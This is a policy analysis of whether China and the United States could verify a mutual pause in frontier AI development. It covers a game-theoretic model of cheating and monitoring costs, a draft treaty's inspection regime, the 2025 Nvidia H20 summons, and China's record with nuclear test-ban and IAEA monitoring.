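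Anthropic's delay will last until January, so Chinese companies still have time to respond. But American restrictions may delay Chinese models during that period anyway, so a late model would be evidence of reciprocity only if its developer had the chips to train it on time and chose to wait.

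## Whether China would accept checks on its compliance

A government that slows down because its rival does needs to know whether the rival is slowing down, or at least to discover a breach early enough to respond. Otherwise it is taking the risks of unilateral restraint, even with an agreement in place. So even a Chinese leadership that wanted to reciprocate would have to let outsiders check Chinese companies, and it would want similar access to American ones.

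### How much time there is to respond

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how much checking a pause would need. A follower starts six months behind a leader and, as in the earlier catch-up example, learns less from the leader as the gap closes. Gan takes from the AI Futures Project the assumption that the follower would need twelve months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. This requires about 81% of the follower's initial progress to come from learning from the leader, compared with 60% in the earlier example, and the rest to come from its own research.

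Both countries then stop improving their models but continue safety research. Their computing power still doubles every six months. Gan assumes that four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that began cheating two years into the pause would start from the same models as on the first day, but would do its own research four times as fast. Its catch-up time falls only by about half, from 12 months to 5.7, because it would learn from the leader no faster than before. Anyone comparing the two countries' public models during those two years would see no change.

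The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its programme and both are back in the race. When inspectors succeed with probability *q*, cheating is worth

1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*)

This drops below 2.5 once *q* passes 32%. A detection rate far below 100% is therefore enough to deter cheating, although at 32% about two out of three attempts would still succeed.

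As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same 32% chance, which costs more. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. With the costs Gan chose, monitoring becomes too expensive when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Is monitoring still worth its cost? |
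|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | No |

The limit comes after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last through month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. A leader that needed two months to restart its programme after an alarm would reach the limit in month 10.9. Gan picked the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The general result is more reliable, because a secret programme gets faster whenever compute grows during a pause, whatever the payoffs.

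The follower in the main example is also weaker than China. Its own research goes only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, whereas Rhodium Group estimates a six-to-one American advantage, which gives China about 17%. In another case Gan works through, with a figure close to that, the follower catches up in 7.6 months from the start, and the agreement is worth its cost for only 2.5 months. This is probably too pessimistic, since it assumes Chinese developers get as much research from their mix of Huawei, smuggled and rented chips as Americans do from the best Nvidia ones. But it suggests that a pause between these two countries would need cheap monitoring from the first day. At half the cost, the same agreement would last more than a year.

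Relaxing chip export controls in return for AI limits would give Beijing a reason to agree, but it would also let China catch up sooner if it cheated, so Washington would need stricter inspections. A cap on new AI chips in both countries would avoid this problem, because the catch-up time shrinks only while compute grows. But like any freeze on current holdings, the cap would preserve the American advantage.

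Gan's main payoffs also assume that governments are only moderately afraid of AI. Greater fear makes a pause more attractive, but it can also weaken the threat to restart that enforces the pause. In the underlying scenario, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than restart. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it from cheating until about six months of safety research had made a race less dangerous.

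The model includes the resources needed for inspection but not the harm a country might suffer by letting a rival see its secrets. That harm could matter more to Beijing.

### What inspectors would ask to see

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The halt is meant to last until researchers can build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades, so the treaty would require much more than a short pause would.

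| Subject | What each country would have to accept |
|---|---|
| Existing chips | Within 120 days, move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites and register the chips' locations, types and serial numbers |
| Data centres | Continuous monitoring by inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and network use |
| Training | None above 10²⁴ operations; between 10²² and 10²⁴, only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
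| New chips | Tracking from the factory to the data centre |
| Researchers | Interviews, and auditors inside high-risk organisations |
| Suspected secret sites | Access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year |

The upper training limit is low, at about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, which is by now an old model. The limit of 16 chips follows from the same numbers, because a hidden cluster of that size could reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

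The chip register would be particularly difficult for China because about a third of China's AI computing power comes from smuggled chips, by Epoch AI's central estimate. If Beijing handed over the serial numbers of those chips, American investigators could trace who had sold them. If it left them out, it would begin the agreement with a false declaration. Negotiators would probably have to promise some kind of amnesty.

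Inspectors could count chips at a declared site fairly easily. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that physical inspections and continuous monitoring can confirm the number and type of chips in a data centre. Undeclared sites are harder because they must first be found. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. Small sites are becoming more important because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden clusters through the suppliers of specialised data centre equipment and checking new buildings for secret rooms during construction.

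The draft treaty's rule for inspecting suspected sites has a serious weakness. The Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the other government would have to decide whether to restart its programme without knowing what was at the site.

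### The summons of Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip that Washington had just allowed the company to sell to China again. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors.

The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry location tracking. This apparently referred to the bipartisan Chip Security Act, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). The regulator also cited American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature.

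An AI treaty might well use the same technology. The MIRI draft lists on-chip mechanisms, including remote shutdown, among its possible methods. If Beijing refuses to allow these in its data centres under any terms, verification will depend much more on human inspectors, who are slower and more intrusive.

But the summons doesn't show that Beijing would reject them whatever the terms. The American bill would have given Washington information about Chinese data centres and given Beijing nothing in return. Under the draft treaty, the Executive Council would have to agree before anyone switched off a chip, so China would have a veto. China could also insist that its engineers help to design the device. Beijing also had commercial motives in 2025, since it was holding back H20 purchases and wanted customers to buy from Huawei. The episode is good evidence that China objects to a switch controlled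 only by America, but weak evidence about whether it would accept shared control. Because of the episode, many Chinese officials first encountered chip tracking as a way to enforce export controls, which will make it harder to present as a neutral tool.

### What China has opened to monitors before

China has experience of international monitoring through the nuclear test-ban treaty. The treaty is not in force, but the organisation that prepares for it, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of stations that monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. Eleven of the stations are in China, and a laboratory is planned there.

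China signed the test-ban treaty in 1996, but its monitoring stations did not begin sending data to Vienna until 1 January 2014, according to the CTBTO's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data* (2014). The organisation certified the first station in December 2016 and had certified five within a year, which it called "excellent work". The CTBTO's *Country Profiles* now lists six certified stations, four installed and one under construction. China has still not concluded the formal agreement that covers these facilities.

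All the certified stations also stopped sending data in 2018 and resumed in August 2019. Fox Business' *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern* reports that the State Department accused China of "blocking the flow of data", while a CTBTO spokeswoman attributed the gap to negotiations over contracts with the stations' operators. Both accounts could be true, since a government that wanted a gap could have drawn out the negotiations. An AI agreement would have trouble surviving a similar dispute, because in Gan's main example a year without data would give a secret programme enough time to catch up.

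China has also benefited from the network. When Washington accused it in February 2026 of a secret test in June 2020, a Chinese ambassador cited the CTBTO's finding that its system had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The organisation later added that it had recorded two very small tremors, twelve seconds apart, at the time of the alleged test. Both were far below the level at which it can identify a test, roughly 500 tonnes of explosive force (CTBTO (2026)). A country that keeps its promises can use monitoring to defend itself, as Beijing has now done. But this defence is weak when the alleged test is too small to detect, and AI inspectors would face a similar limit with small clusters.

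China gives up little by hosting seismic stations, because stations in other countries can also detect a Chinese explosion and seismic data don't reveal how a warhead works. Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are more like data centre visits.

In 1985 China became the last of the five recognised nuclear powers to offer civilian sites for inspection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. It made the offer after inspectors first visited the Soviet Union. China signed an inspection agreement in 1988 and an additional protocol in 1998. In 2002 it became the first nuclear power to complete the domestic steps for such a protocol, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Safeguards* (2010).

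IAEA inspections are voluntary for nuclear powers, and China chooses which sites to offer. According to Hiroshima for Peace, China and Russia are less open to the IAEA than the United States, Britain and France are. Their protocols also do not provide for "complementary access", visits in which inspectors look for undeclared nuclear material. The United States was the first nuclear power to host such a visit.

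China has thus accepted sensors on its soil and inspectors at places it chose. Nothing in this nuclear record comes close to letting foreigners visit a suspected secret site at a day's notice, which a pause would eventually require. The Soviet Union also rejected on-site inspection for decades. Its first big arms control agreements with the United States, in the early 1970s, relied on satellites and other remote methods, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). But by 1987 it had agreed to thirteen years of inspections at former missile factories. Satellites could also help monitor AI by revealing large new data centres, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one.

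### What Chinese scholars and officials have written

Chinese officials have said much more about the need for AI rules than about how anyone would check compliance. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects the most encouraging statements since 2017. They include China's support in 2023 for discussing an international AI institution within the UN, and a Chinese ambassador's wish for humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". It lists no statement accepting foreign inspectors in data centres, although MIRI wants a treaty and had every reason to include an offer of inspections.

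Scholars have been more specific. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises what several of them published around Trump's visit in May 2026. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and preferred narrow exchanges, such as on how to evaluate models. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted red lines that both countries could accept for AI in nuclear command systems, supported by more detailed ways to assess and control the risks.

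Cai Cuihong of Fudan University came closest to setting terms for verification. She wanted China and the United States to exchange safety incident reports and methods for testing models. But she wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance frameworks that the United States had defined alone. She also warned against using AI security as a pretext to restrict open-source models or cloud services.

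Cai's condition rules out American inspectors applying American rules. It could allow a system that China helps to write and that applies equally to both countries, which is roughly what the MIRI draft proposes. However, none of these scholars speaks for the government. Exchanging test methods also reveals far less than opening a data centre to inspectors, so even a country intent on racing could comfortably accept everything on the scholars' lists.

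### Would Americans accept the same terms?

American companies and agencies would also have reasons to refuse checks. Under the MIRI draft, a Chinese inspector in an American data centre would check the training code and could withhold approval. Anthropic has just delayed a training run partly to protect its models from theft, and the US government accuses Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale, so neither seems likely to welcome such an inspector.

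Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information. They think armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, and propose less physical access and more automated checks for those sites. That would make the treaty easier to sign, but it would create an obvious place to hide a secret programme. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists fear of Chinese espionage as one of three obstacles to a joint inspection agency, and considers an agency of American allies, without China, more likely.

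Beijing can also doubt that Washington would keep its side of a bargain. The United States has never ratified the test ban treaty, and Trump said in November 2025 that "we're gonna test also" (TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*). That year Washington also dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute (China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*). Fudan University noted that around the time of the May 2026 summit, a House committee advanced a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. An official in Beijing could reasonably ask whether Washington would use a register of China's chips to choose targets for its next round of controls.

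Inspection would also benefit the two sides unevenly. Beijing already learns a great deal about American data centres from journalists, company filings and local planning disputes, whereas Washington knows less about Chinese ones. Equal inspections would therefore probably reveal more new information about China. China might refuse them because it planned to cheat, or out of the ordinary caution of the weaker side, and American negotiators would struggle to tell which.

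The United States could learn more about China's willingness to accept checks from a small trial than from asking Beijing to accept the whole system. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with measures to build confidence and transparency, well before any limit on training. For instance, each country might let the other measure the power use of one large data centre for a month. If Beijing chose the site, as it does for nuclear inspections, its agreement would be weak evidence, because even a government racing to lead in AI could open one data centre to inspectors. The evidence would be considerably stronger if China let the Americans pick from a list of its large data centres, with Chinese inspectors allowed to do the same in the United States.
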